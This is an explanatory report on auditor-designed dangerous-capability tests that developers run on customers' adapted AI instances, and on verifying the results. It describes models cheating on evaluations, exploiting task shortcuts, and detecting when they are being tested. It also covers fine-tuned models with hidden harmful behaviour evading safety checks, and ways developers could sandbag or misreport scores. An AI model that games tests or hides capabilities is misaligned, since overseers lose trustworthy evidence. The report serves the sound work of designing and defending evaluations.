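# Auditor-designed AI tests that developers run on customers' adapted instances, and how the reported results can be verified

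## Adapted instances and why the developer ends up running the test

Developer-run testing of adapted AI instances is a way to check AI systems that have changed since their release. An outside auditor writes a test, and the developer runs it on the copies its customers use and reports only the totals to the auditor. Outside auditors mostly examine a model once, around the time of its release, but many customers then use a version that keeps memories of them, has been trained further on their data, or follows their standing instructions. Auditors usually cannot open these private versions, and what they learned about the original may not hold for them.

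The base model is the model as the developer releases it, before it is adapted. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An adapted instance is a deployed copy changed for one user or customer by stored memory, further training, or lasting instructions and tools. "Copy" is used loosely, because a million users with different memories may share one set of weights, and their instances then differ only in the text that the software gives the model with each question. The developer is the company that built the model and hosts the adapted instances. The auditor is the outside body (private, non-profit or governmental) that designs the test and judges the result.

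### How a copy comes to differ

ChatGPT is a familiar example of stored memory. A background process goes through a user's past conversations and writes a summary, which the model uses in later chats. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the current version, shows two answers to a question about what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general shopping list and advised the user to check that the parts matched. With memory, it named the user's camera, underwater housing and both flash models, and identified one trigger by its part number.

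Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* describes one method, from 2025. The customer uploads prompts and a grading function. The training software scores several candidate answers to each prompt and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A company might use this to instil its house style or internal policies. Microsoft counts hundreds of customers who use fine-tuned versions of just two older OpenAI models. OpenAI is winding down its own fine-tuning service, according to a notice it added in May 2026 to *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Existing customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models they have already fine-tuned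 will keep running after that, until OpenAI retires the base models.

Lasting instructions and tools are the remaining kind of change. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that the default model now draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail. If an accountant has written a standing instruction to follow the firm's rules and has connected a mailbox, the assistant works from material that no tester of the base model saw. Even the accountant may not have a full list of that material, since OpenAI warns that the memory summary it shows users may not include every detail or source the system can use.

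Any of these changes can alter the score on a capability test, which is a set of tasks measuring what a system can do, here mainly things that could cause serious harm. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write a system's output as a draw from the distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the question and z is the system's internal state, including its weights, memories and anything else it has accumulated. A frozen model has the same z for every user. The formula was devised for systems that keep learning by themselves after release, but it also applies to a copy that a customer has fine-tuned once. A different z can produce a different answer to the same question, so the score can rise or fall. Heavy training in one field can erase skill in others, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Tools can add skill. *Comprehensive AI governance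 requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and was the first such agent to discover a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the software's makers). A system's willingness to answer can also change, and *Context Scaling* (2026) lists refusals among the behaviours that repeated memory updates can alter while the weights stay fixed.

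Most adapted instances are probably unremarkable. Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, say that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully extend what those models can do. If they are right, the auditor is looking for a few outliers in a very large population, and testing two or three instances would probably miss them.

### What each party wants to keep private

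| Party | Wants to keep private | Needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Test questions, scoring rules | Evidence that the result describes the instances people use |
| Developer | Model weights, design and training methods, details of safeguards | Assurance that the test leaks nothing and stays within agreed limits |
| Customer or user | Conversations, memories, files, training examples | Assurance that no outsider reads them |
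| Regulator or public | Little, apart from hazardous material in government tests | A figure sound enough to act on |

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict between developer and evaluator in set notation. P_M is what the developer (the model's owner) wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the developer. A privacy problem exists when the two overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual when what the evaluator wants to keep from the developer also overlaps with what the developer needs from the evaluator (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). For example, the developer may want to watch the evaluator's activity for security reasons, which would reveal the test questions.

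Developers are understandably wary of giving outsiders access. Weights cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and a thief who copies them has the whole product. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identified seven categories of security risk from outside access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that Google supported. The risks range from theft of the model to access that continues after the work ends. They found that developers were restricting access for fear of these risks, and that evaluators were going without information they needed.

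Auditors have their own reasons to keep test questions secret. Some questions about weapons or hacking are dangerous in themselves, and if questions leak into training data, a model can recall the answers instead of working them out. To prevent such leaks, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles. They held back the fully private set because every question sent to a commercial model passes through the developer's computers.

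Adapted instances add a customer to this two-party scheme, with its own private set P_C. P_C and R_E are hard to keep from overlapping, since the customer's memories and training examples are what make the instance worth testing. The developer has also made promises about this data. According to OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company does not by default train on content from its business and education customers. A business that chose the service on those terms would hardly expect a stranger to read the same content for an audit. Yet the public's stake lies largely in these customers' instances. Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that deploy it.

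### Who runs the test

An auditor could ask for access to the instance itself. Work on evaluator access has advanced quickly, though nearly all of it concerns the model at release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort what evaluators may receive into model access, information and time. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next fragment of text, and the ability to fine-tune. White-box access opens the internal computations in full. Information covers the training data, the deployment settings, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. From these they build three levels:

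- AL1: black-box access with minimal information, where the auditor may get no more than bare assertions about the developer's internal results.
- AL2: grey-box access with substantial information.
- AL3: white-box access with comprehensive information.

The two lower levels allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has assurance levels that similarly tie an auditor's confidence to the depth of access. In January 2026, practice lagged well behind these levels. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had had about a week, and none had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

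None of the three levels includes a customer's memories or files, and adding them would be a substantial extension. Even black-box access would reveal private information. An outsider who asked that photographer's ChatGPT the flash question would learn what equipment the photographer owns. Direct testing would also take too long, since an evaluation team that spent one week on each instance, one after another, would need about nineteen years to test a thousand. Direct access does let the auditor see the answers first-hand, which both alternatives give up to some degree.

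The auditor can instead test a stand-in built to resemble a customer's instance. The auditor might fill the stand-in's memory with invented conversations, or fine-tune the base model on data similar to the customer's and compare scores before and after. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) recommend this second method for specialised models in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. The comparison shows what the fine-tuning changed, which *Thomson* (2026), an account of a model made by training an existing one further, treats as a separate question from how capable the result is. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes that run a system through long artificial histories and pause its learning at intervals to test it. Testing a stand-in uses no customer data, and the auditor keeps control of the whole procedure.

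Stand-ins can work quite well for some purposes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a simulation of ordinary use correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 categories with large changes, compared with 7 of 13 for deliberately challenging prompts. But those were rates across a whole deployment, which a dangerous capability in a single customer's copy would barely affect. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that small differences in an instance's history may grow into large differences in behaviour, and that every simulated history may lead to harmless habits while some real one does not. Testing the base model more thoroughly does not solve this problem either, since *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update.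 The auditor also lacks the data most likely to give an instance unusual skill, such as a laboratory's unpublished results.

That leaves the developer to run the auditor's test. In this code-to-data arrangement, the auditor sends the test to where the private data are held, and only approved results leave. The auditor receives an aggregate result, meaning a total, rate or distribution over many instances that identifies none of them. The idea predates its use on AI models, and software such as the open-source library PySyft supports it. Tlaie and Farrell treat a similar arrangement as a separate level of access, "de facto white-box", in which an evaluator can run any process on a model without copying its parameters.

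When the developer runs the test, customers' data and the weights stay with a company that already holds both. The developer hosts all the instances and can test thousands in parallel, while an auditor would have to negotiate with customers one by one. It also doesn't need a secure room for visitors or vetting of outside staff. The main expense is computing. Five attempts at each of 200 tasks on 1,000 instances makes a million runs. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge it infeasible to retest systems that adapt often and separately for each user, so any result describes a selection of instances at one moment. The test must also leave no trace in the instance. Fazl Barez notes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that a system that learns from its use can also learn from being evaluated, and may come to pass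 tests without being safe.

In exchange, the auditor gives up the secrecy of its test and its own view of the evidence. Bucknall and colleagues observe that most proposals for private auditing let the developer see the test, and one requires the developer to approve all of the auditor's code.

### The judged party produces the evidence

A developer that runs the auditor's test produces the evidence on which the auditor will judge it. On a test of dangerous capabilities, its commercial interest favours a low score, which it can easily get by trying less hard. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI developer would not need such software, because it generally knows when a test is under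 way and controls the system throughout.

Whether to believe the reported figure comes down to three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

Checking that the developer ran the right test involves more than checking the questions. The harness, the software around the model, sets the prompts, tools, time and token limits, retries and scoring. A developer could use every question as written and still halve the time limit. Elicitation, the effort to get a system's best possible performance, is even harder to specify, and an engineer can produce the same low score through overwork or dishonesty.

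The developer could run the test on the wrong instances. New accounts with empty memories would score much like the base model, and so would real customers' instances with memory switched off for the test. Volkswagen did roughly the latter when regulators tested the right cars, but in a different condition from the one they were driven in. Outsiders have little to check the developer's claim against. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers and found none that fully connected a published safety evaluation to the system it was serving.

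Misreporting here means reporting a materially false or misleading result, whether intentionally or through carelessness. For example, a developer might run the test three times and submit only the most flattering run, or report an average that hides a few alarming instances.

A poor test can produce a misleading figure even when the developer passes on all three counts. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models have begun to cheat more in evaluations and to learn when they are being evaluated. The auditor now has to deal with that problem without seeing the individual answers.

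## How an outside test is run inside the developer's systems

A fictional developer hosts 1,000,000 adapted instances, and an auditor wants to know how many have become dangerously good at hacking. Testing them all would cost too much, so the developer will test 3,000 drawn from the full list. The test has 200 tasks with five attempts at each, or 1,000 attempts per instance and three million in all. An instance solves a task if any of the five attempts succeeds, and the auditor counts an instance as flagged if it solves at least 60 tasks. The auditor will see only the number of flagged instances and the spread of scores, not customers' files or individual answers.

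| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Writing | The auditor's question | Tasks, harness, scoring rule |
| 2. Rehearsal | The test and some invented instances | Code that runs |
| 3. Review | The auditor's code | Approval, a request for changes, or refusal |
| 4. Freezing | 3,000 live instances | 3,000 copies, cut off from the customers |
| 5. Running | The copies and the tasks | Transcripts of three million attempts |
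| 6. Scoring | The transcripts and the scoring rule | A score for each instance |
| 7. Release | 3,000 scores | Totals for the auditor |

*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an AI Lab Watch blog post about pre-release testing, suggested a similar arrangement for researchers who study models' internal workings. They would send code, and the lab would run it on its private models and return the results. PySyft, made by the non-profit OpenMined, is a working system of this kind. Outsiders have used it on social media logs, training data and a small public model. None of those projects tested customers' adapted instances, so they offer no precedent for the freezing step.

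### Writing and rehearsing the test

A score depends on the harness as well as the tasks, and the right harness depends on what the auditor wants to claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about the most a system can do from claims about how systems compare. A tester making the first kind of claim gives the system whatever tools and settings suit it, while a tester comparing systems holds the settings fixed. The auditor in the example wants to make both kinds of claim, because it is looking for dangerous skill but needs scores that are comparable across customers. OpenAI says that tuning a harness separately for each system and task is impractical even in ordinary evaluations. A workable compromise might be to use one standard harness and add the tools each customer has connected to their instance.

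The harness's limits on the number and length of attempts can affect results as much as its tools do. An instance with a 5% chance of solving a task on one attempt has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, and a 40% chance in ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on its simulated hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. A harness can also lower a model's score by omitting a useful feature. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context as a run grows long.

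An auditor can therefore elicit too weakly by accident, in which case the number of flagged instances is only a minimum for that budget. A developer that advises on the settings could cause the same problem on purpose, and it usually knows its models better than the auditor does. One safeguard is to have another outside group review the settings before the run. OpenAI did something like this for gpt-oss, its downloadable models. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the company's own tests of what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning, and recommended improvements instead of repeating the tests.

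The auditor then writes and tries out code on mock data. In PySyft, the data holder uploads the real dataset and a mock version with the same columns but invented values, and the auditor downloads the mock version to work on. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* demonstrates this with a small log of text produced by GPT-2, an early language model. For adapted instances, the mock data would be invented customers with memories, files and connected tools.

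In 2023, LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion let four outside researchers query the logs of their recommendation systems through PySyft. The project belonged to the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, online services and civil society groups formed after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. LinkedIn's data covered 70 million occasions on which its software had ranked a feed, and Dailymotion's covered 10 million recommendations. Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025) report in *Private Map-Secure Reduce* that LinkedIn's mock data was smaller than the real data and followed a bell curve, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. Code that had worked on the mock data therefore had problems on the real data, and the researchers had to learn what the real data looked like through repeated requests. Wagh and colleagues still think the study would have been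 impossible without the mock data.

Invented customers would probably mislead an auditor in the same way. A developer's engineers might give each one twenty neat memories, when some real customers have thousands that contradict one another. If the auditor then sets a context limit that suits the invented customers, the harness will cut off much of what makes a heavily adapted instance unusual. A developer could cause this deliberately or through haste.

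The rehearsal also has to catch broken tasks, such as those with missing files or wrong answer keys. Auditors normally find many of these by reading transcripts, which they won't have here. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* similarly concludes from a project on a private dataset that evaluators should measure how well their test works before they send it, because this is hard to measure on data they can't see.

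### Review and the power to refuse

Dailymotion and LinkedIn reviewed the researchers' code in different ways. Dailymotion's data governance team checked every query by hand. The researchers proposed studying whether the platform's algorithms favoured videos with a high "suggestiveness" score (a measure of violent and sexual content), and sent their code with an explanation of what it would do. LinkedIn automated its review with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that no single person's records can noticeably change it. The company set a privacy budget, and each answer uses up part of it. Researchers who use some of the budget debugging their code have less left for their research question. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, an entry in the British government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, instead describes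 both platforms as using a privacy budget.

The researchers learned things that outsiders could not have seen. Dailymotion's main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, promoted videos across the whole range of suggestiveness, while the other two handled only videos with suggestiveness scores below 0.5. The top 10% of videos received 75% of the main algorithm's recommendations, compared with 25% for the equivalent group on LinkedIn. LinkedIn posts about technology, finance and law were two to three times as common as those industries' share of American jobs would suggest, though that probably has more to do with who posts than with how the algorithm works. The researchers also avoided legal liability for the data because they never saw it directly, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*.

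Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, summarise the Dailymotion result as showing that the algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. This is compatible with the figures from Wagh and colleagues but sounds more reassuring, and readers can't check the records to decide between the two accounts.

Either company could have stopped the work at any point. Beers and Toner note that in PySyft's deployments so far, owners could refuse any question, and they suggest legislation as a backstop. One American bill would require social media companies to give internal data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation has approved. Evaluators of AI models are in no stronger a position because they work by voluntary agreement. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer can walk away if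 it dislikes the terms.

Requests to change a test are harder to judge than an outright refusal, which is at least visible. A developer might genuinely want to save computing by limiting each attempt to ten minutes, but that limit could still remove most of the test's power. The auditor can respond by publishing every change the developer asked for, with the reason it gave, next to the result.

### Freezing the instances and running the tasks

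Unlike querying a log, testing an instance with memory may change it. The developer therefore copies the weights, memories, standing instructions, files and list of tools of each of the 3,000 instances at a single moment, and the customer keeps using the original. The copy can read its memories but must have no way of writing to the customer's account. Otherwise, a photographer might find the assistant recalling an attempt to break into a server that was part of the test.

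Connected tools need more care, because a copy with access to a live mailbox could send real e-mails. The developer has to substitute a replica mailbox, but an empty one would leave the copy weaker than the original. The developer also has to keep its misuse monitoring from attributing the test's 1,000 hacking attempts to the customer and suspending the account.

Every attempt must start from the same frozen state. Otherwise, an instance that stores memories would begin its fifth attempt with memories of the first four. Resetting the copy makes the attempts comparable, but the results may understate what a persistent user could achieve, because that user's instance would keep its memories of what had already failed.

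The copies may not match the originals. According to the British portfolio entry, a model copied to an auditor can drift from the production version. The same can happen inside the developer's systems if, for example, a snapshot leaves out the index that an assistant uses to search its customer's files. A developer could also substitute a different version on purpose. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier. Evaluators could then check that two results concern the same version without learning anything else about it, but only if the developer assigns the identifiers honestly.

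During the run, many attempts will fail for reasons unrelated to skill. Safety filters will block some answers, so the auditor has to specify in advance whether the filters stay on. The score measures what the customer could get from the instance today if they are on, or what someone who bypassed them could get if they are off. OpenAI recommends that reports state how many results were affected by refusals. Crashes should be counted separately. If 150 of 3,000 instances fail to load and the developer leaves them out, the result covers only 2,850, and the missing ones are likely to be those with the most unusual tools and the largest memories.

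Crashes also give the developer a legitimate reason to rerun parts of the test, and reruns make it easy to lower the result. Suppose that 40 of the 3,000 instances each have an even chance of reaching the 60-task line in any run. A single run would flag about 20 of them. If the developer ran the whole test five times and submitted the lowest total, it would report about 16. If it instead kept each instance's lowest score from the five runs, it would report about one, because an instance would count only if it reached the line in all five runs, which has a (½)⁵, or 3%, chance of happening.

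Reruns can bias the results even if nobody intends it. An engineer may suspect a fault and rerun an instance after a surprisingly high score, but not after a surprisingly low one. The auditor's instructions should therefore state who may order a rerun and on what grounds, and the developer should report how many reruns there were.

### Scoring and release

A program can do most of the scoring for hacking tasks, for example by checking whether the instance retrieved a hidden password. But the instance might have found the password in an answer file that the task's author forgot to remove. METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.4. At first, the model seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when reviewers discounted the successes that came from exploiting shortcuts.

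In a developer-run test, the developer's staff would probably have to do that review, because the transcripts may quote a customer's files. Each success they disallow moves the score in the developer's favor. The auditor could ask for the number of flagged instances before and after these corrections, which would at least reveal a large difference.

Deliberate underperformance by the model is harder to detect from total scores. Apollo, another evaluation group, tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where the model understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. In 52% of samples, however, Apollo's reviewers found moderate or stronger signs in its written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, which an auditor with only the scores would have missed.

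A data holder's knowledge can also improve the scoring. The non-profit research group EleutherAI hosted a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents, some of which the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied. An outside evaluator wrote a keyword search for three fairly harmless microbes, as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and submitted it through PySyft for approval. The search flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI's staff used their own expertise to inspect these and released a summary but kept the documents private.

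The search worked better for some topics than for others. For the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, 79% of the documents it returned were relevant, and it found 79% of the relevant ones. For influenza the figures were 21% and 57%, and for RSV, a respiratory virus, they were 11% and 60%. The project could calculate what the search had missed because it already knew which documents were relevant, but the auditor of 3,000 private instances has no comparable list of correct answers.

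The last step is to decide what leaves the developer's systems. In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner runs the auditor's code on the real data, looks at the result and then enters a command that deposits it for the auditor. The owner can therefore withhold a result after seeing it, and the auditor cannot tell whether the owner deposited a different number. OpenMined asks how auditors can know that results "haven't been faked", but leaves the answer to later posts. The simplest of its five proposed setups, which the tutorial uses, requires the auditor to trust that the data are genuine, and the more elaborate ones add ways to verify this. The EleutherAI project also left proof of an honest run to future work.

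Setting the release rule before the run removes some of this discretion. The developer in the example could agree to send the number of flagged instances, the number of crashes and the spread of scores by a fixed date, whatever the results. Privacy can still limit what the auditor learns, because data holders often withhold the exact count for any group smaller than, say, ten, in case someone identifies a customer. If only four instances are flagged, the auditor learns only that there were fewer than ten, even though a handful of dangerous instances may be what it was looking for.

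### Secret questions and unread code

A developer that reads the test can prepare for it. Leaked questions usually raise a model's score, but a developer that wants a low hacking score could use them to get one, perhaps by adding a filter that blocks those 200 tasks and anything worded like them. Retraining thousands of fine-tuned copies would take a lot of work, but a single filter can cover all million instances. Knowing the scoring rule also helps, since the developer needs to block only enough tasks to leave an instance with 59. Bucknall and colleagues similarly point out that if a developer knows evaluators will measure only the share of true cases a classifier catches, it can raise that share at the expense of other measures.

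If a developer runs a test without being able to read it, the code could copy customers' files into its output. Even an average score can hold about six characters of text if it is reported to fifteen decimal places. An honest auditor might also leak data by accident, since programmers often have their code print whatever entry caused an error. A developer that has promised to protect its business customers' data has good reason to insist on reading the code first, and PySyft's standard procedure lets it do so.

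Reading the test can also help a developer improve it. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff on an early audit by METR, then called ARC. After seeing the final report, the staff thought they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information, and that independence may be worth some wasted effort. That reply is weaker for customers' instances, because the auditor has no direct access to them.

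One partial remedy is to let the developer read the code but not the questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot in which the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried this. The institute provided a biology dataset and the code for putting its questions to a model, and Anthropic provided the model. Both sides read and signed the code, and either could refuse. They then sent the dataset and the model to a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's owner. The setup kept the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the institute, although the institute's researchers could see the model's architecture. Only the researcher who started the run received the results.

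The whole process took 28 minutes, but transferring the data, running the test and delivering the results took only 71 seconds. Most of the rest was spent agreeing on what to run. Participants found the technical detail heavy and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. The test used only five rows of data and GPT-2 as the model, and a real harness would take far longer to review. Both the dataset and the model were already public, so the pilot did not protect any real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges this in announcing a 2026 enclave test of a Gemini model, which did protect real secrets.

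Without an enclave, the questions eventually reach the developer's servers in readable form, but the auditor can limit how long the developer has to exploit them. The developer can freeze the 3,000 copies before it receives the questions, and the auditor can write new questions for each round. The developer could still add a filter in the hours between receiving the questions and starting the run. To limit the harm from code it hasn't read, the developer can run that code without an internet connection, on copies the code can't alter, and release only a few rounded numbers. With those precautions, it might read the harness in full, look at a dozen sample tasks and accept the others unseen. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined is also developing ways for researchers to keep their code private.

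Bucknall and colleagues also propose a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation and tell each side what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and a suitable intermediary may be hard to find. Writing about banks and hospitals, OpenMined notes that an organisation with enough expertise to look after an industry's data usually works in that industry, and so may have a conflict of interest. The same is probably true of anyone qualified to review hacking tests for AI systems. If the intermediary can also see the instances' answers, one more outsider can read customers' data.

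## Checks that developers already run on customers' models and data

Microsoft and OpenAI already run automatic tests on the models their customers fine-tune, and OpenAI also tests new models on users' past conversations. The companies designed these tests themselves, and most check for harmful content rather than dangerous capabilities. The PySyft pilots had outside designers and private data, but no customers' models. No document about these tests from the companies or their reviewers mentions running an auditor's dangerous-capability test on customers' live instances.

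| Test | Designer | What it runs on | What the company keeps or publishes | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure fine-tuning check | Microsoft | Each customer's new fine-tuned model | A yes-or-no verdict | The customer sees which categories failed |
| OpenAI fine-tuning check | OpenAI | Each customer's new fine-tuned model | Not stated | The customer sees results by category |
| Past-conversation test | OpenAI | A new model answering old conversations | Rates of misbehaviour | The published rates |
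| gpt-oss fine-tuning tests | OpenAI, with outside advice | Copies that OpenAI fine-tuned itself | A paper and a model card | Reviewers saw a draft and some transcripts |
| Virology questions | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | The base model | A score | The published score |

### Automatic checks on fine-tuned models

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, where customers can fine-tune them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, software scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and rejects the job if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, the service simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often the model produces content in the same categories. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't change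 the thresholds.

The second check runs in a private workspace for that customer, and Microsoft logs only whether the model is deployable. Microsoft confirms this on its privacy page for the service and promises customers that OpenAI can't see their prompts, the model's answers or their training data. OpenAI, which built the model, therefore knows less about the adapted copy than Microsoft, which hosts it. An auditor who wanted to test Azure customers' instances would need Microsoft's cooperation, not just OpenAI's.

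A yes-or-no record protects customers well but is of little use to an auditor. An auditor with 10,000 verdicts could calculate what share of models Microsoft had blocked, but not how close the others came to the limit. Customers learn more, because the failure message names the categories and suggests that they revise their data and try again. Honest customers need this feedback, but a dishonest one could use it to find out what passes, and Microsoft doesn't charge for training runs that fail the check.

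OpenAI's check covers 13 categories, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. They include harassment, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on how to commit illegal acts. OpenAI blocks a model if too many of its answers fail, using a preset threshold for each category. Customers can look up their results by category. OpenAI doesn't say what records it keeps, so they may or may not be more useful to an auditor than Microsoft's.

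Both checks measure how readily a model produces objectionable content. Neither measures its capabilities, so a model could pass every category and still be unusually good at finding software flaws. OpenAI also looks for dangerous use by automatically classifying the requests customers send to GPT-5. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI sends a warning and, usually after seven days, cuts off its access. It may also block individual users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. This monitoring of live use shows what people ask for, but it doesn't measure what their instances can do.

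The verdicts can also be unstable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same settings and random seed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. This is one customer's account, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a more general problem. Across 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, safety scores varied even when only incidental details of training changed. A model near the threshold may therefore pass or fail by luck, and a verdict reported without a score doesn't show how near it was.

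Both companies block models that fail, so an auditor who sampled live fine-tuned instances would find only models that had passed, some perhaps after several attempts. The auditor would also need records of the failures to learn what customers had tried to build.

OpenAI will have fewer new fine-tuned models to check. Its *Deprecations* page shows that the company closed fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026. On July 2 it also stopped new training by customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It scheduled the removal of fine-tuned versions of several older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, for October 23. The checks appear to continue for remaining customers, since OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide stated in June that the company runs them on all fine-tuned models.

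OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but Microsoft (2026) announced in April that customers could train o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from more than 13 Azure regions. It isn't clear whether the Azure check covers this model, because the preview page names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, while the privacy page refers to fine-tuned models in general. As OpenAI's service closes, more of its adapted instances will differ only in their memories, instructions and tools. A check that runs once, at the end of training, doesn't examine those instances.

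### How much a check on fine-tuned models can catch

Neither company publishes how many harmful models its check misses. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied the problem from outside in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They used OpenAI's service to make eight models with hidden harmful behaviour and five harmless ones for comparison. All of them got past the existing defences. The experiment shows that some harmful models get through OpenAI's check, but it can't show what share the check stops, because the researchers chose models that got through.

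The researchers then had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, act as an investigator. It could read the customer's training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a standard set of 330 harmful requests and write its own code. At the end of each audit, it gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits, giving the investigator different combinations of tools. The main result comes from the 260 audits in which the investigator had every tool, 20 for each of the 13 models.

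With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models, the investigator detected the harmful ones 56.2% of the time. The detection rate was 19.4% using only the standard set of harmful requests, 23.1% reading only the training data, and 1.4% questioning the models without seeing the data. Of these methods, the standard set of requests is most like the companies' automatic checks, so those checks may well miss most models of this kind.

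The 56.2% figure is uncertain because only 100 of the 260 audits were of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. When the researchers allowed none, detection fell to 6.2% with the full set of tools, although it was still 45.3% with a smaller set. Some of the harmless models were also hard cases, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A newer investigator might do better than Claude Sonnet 4, but newer models might also hide more.

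Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a burden for a developer that hosts many models. Suppose a developer hosts 10,000 fine-tuned models, of which 10 are harmful. An investigator with these error rates would flag about 6 of the 10, along with about 100 harmless ones. Someone would have to examine the private data of about a hundred innocent customers to find the six harmful models. If the developer reported only the total number of flagged models, about 106, the auditor might conclude that the problem was ten times worse than it was.

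The investigator would suit a code-to-data arrangement quite well. It needs the customer's training data and both versions of the model, which the host already has, and it reduces each audit to one number. Egler and colleagues have released the code, so an auditor could adapt it and ask a developer to run it. But it was built to detect harmful behaviour that someone has trained into a model, so it would need different tasks to find an instance that had become dangerously skilled through legitimate training.

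### Tests on users' past conversations

OpenAI's other kind of test uses customers' data but not their instances. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI, before releasing the model, took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, stripped of identifying details, and deleted the last answer in each. GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer, and software labelled any misbehaviour. From this, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 answers.

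The follow-up paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, chats with attached files, and everything sent through the API, which businesses use to build on its models. These exclusions protect customers and simplify the work, but they also leave out many of the users whose instances are likely to be the most heavily adapted.

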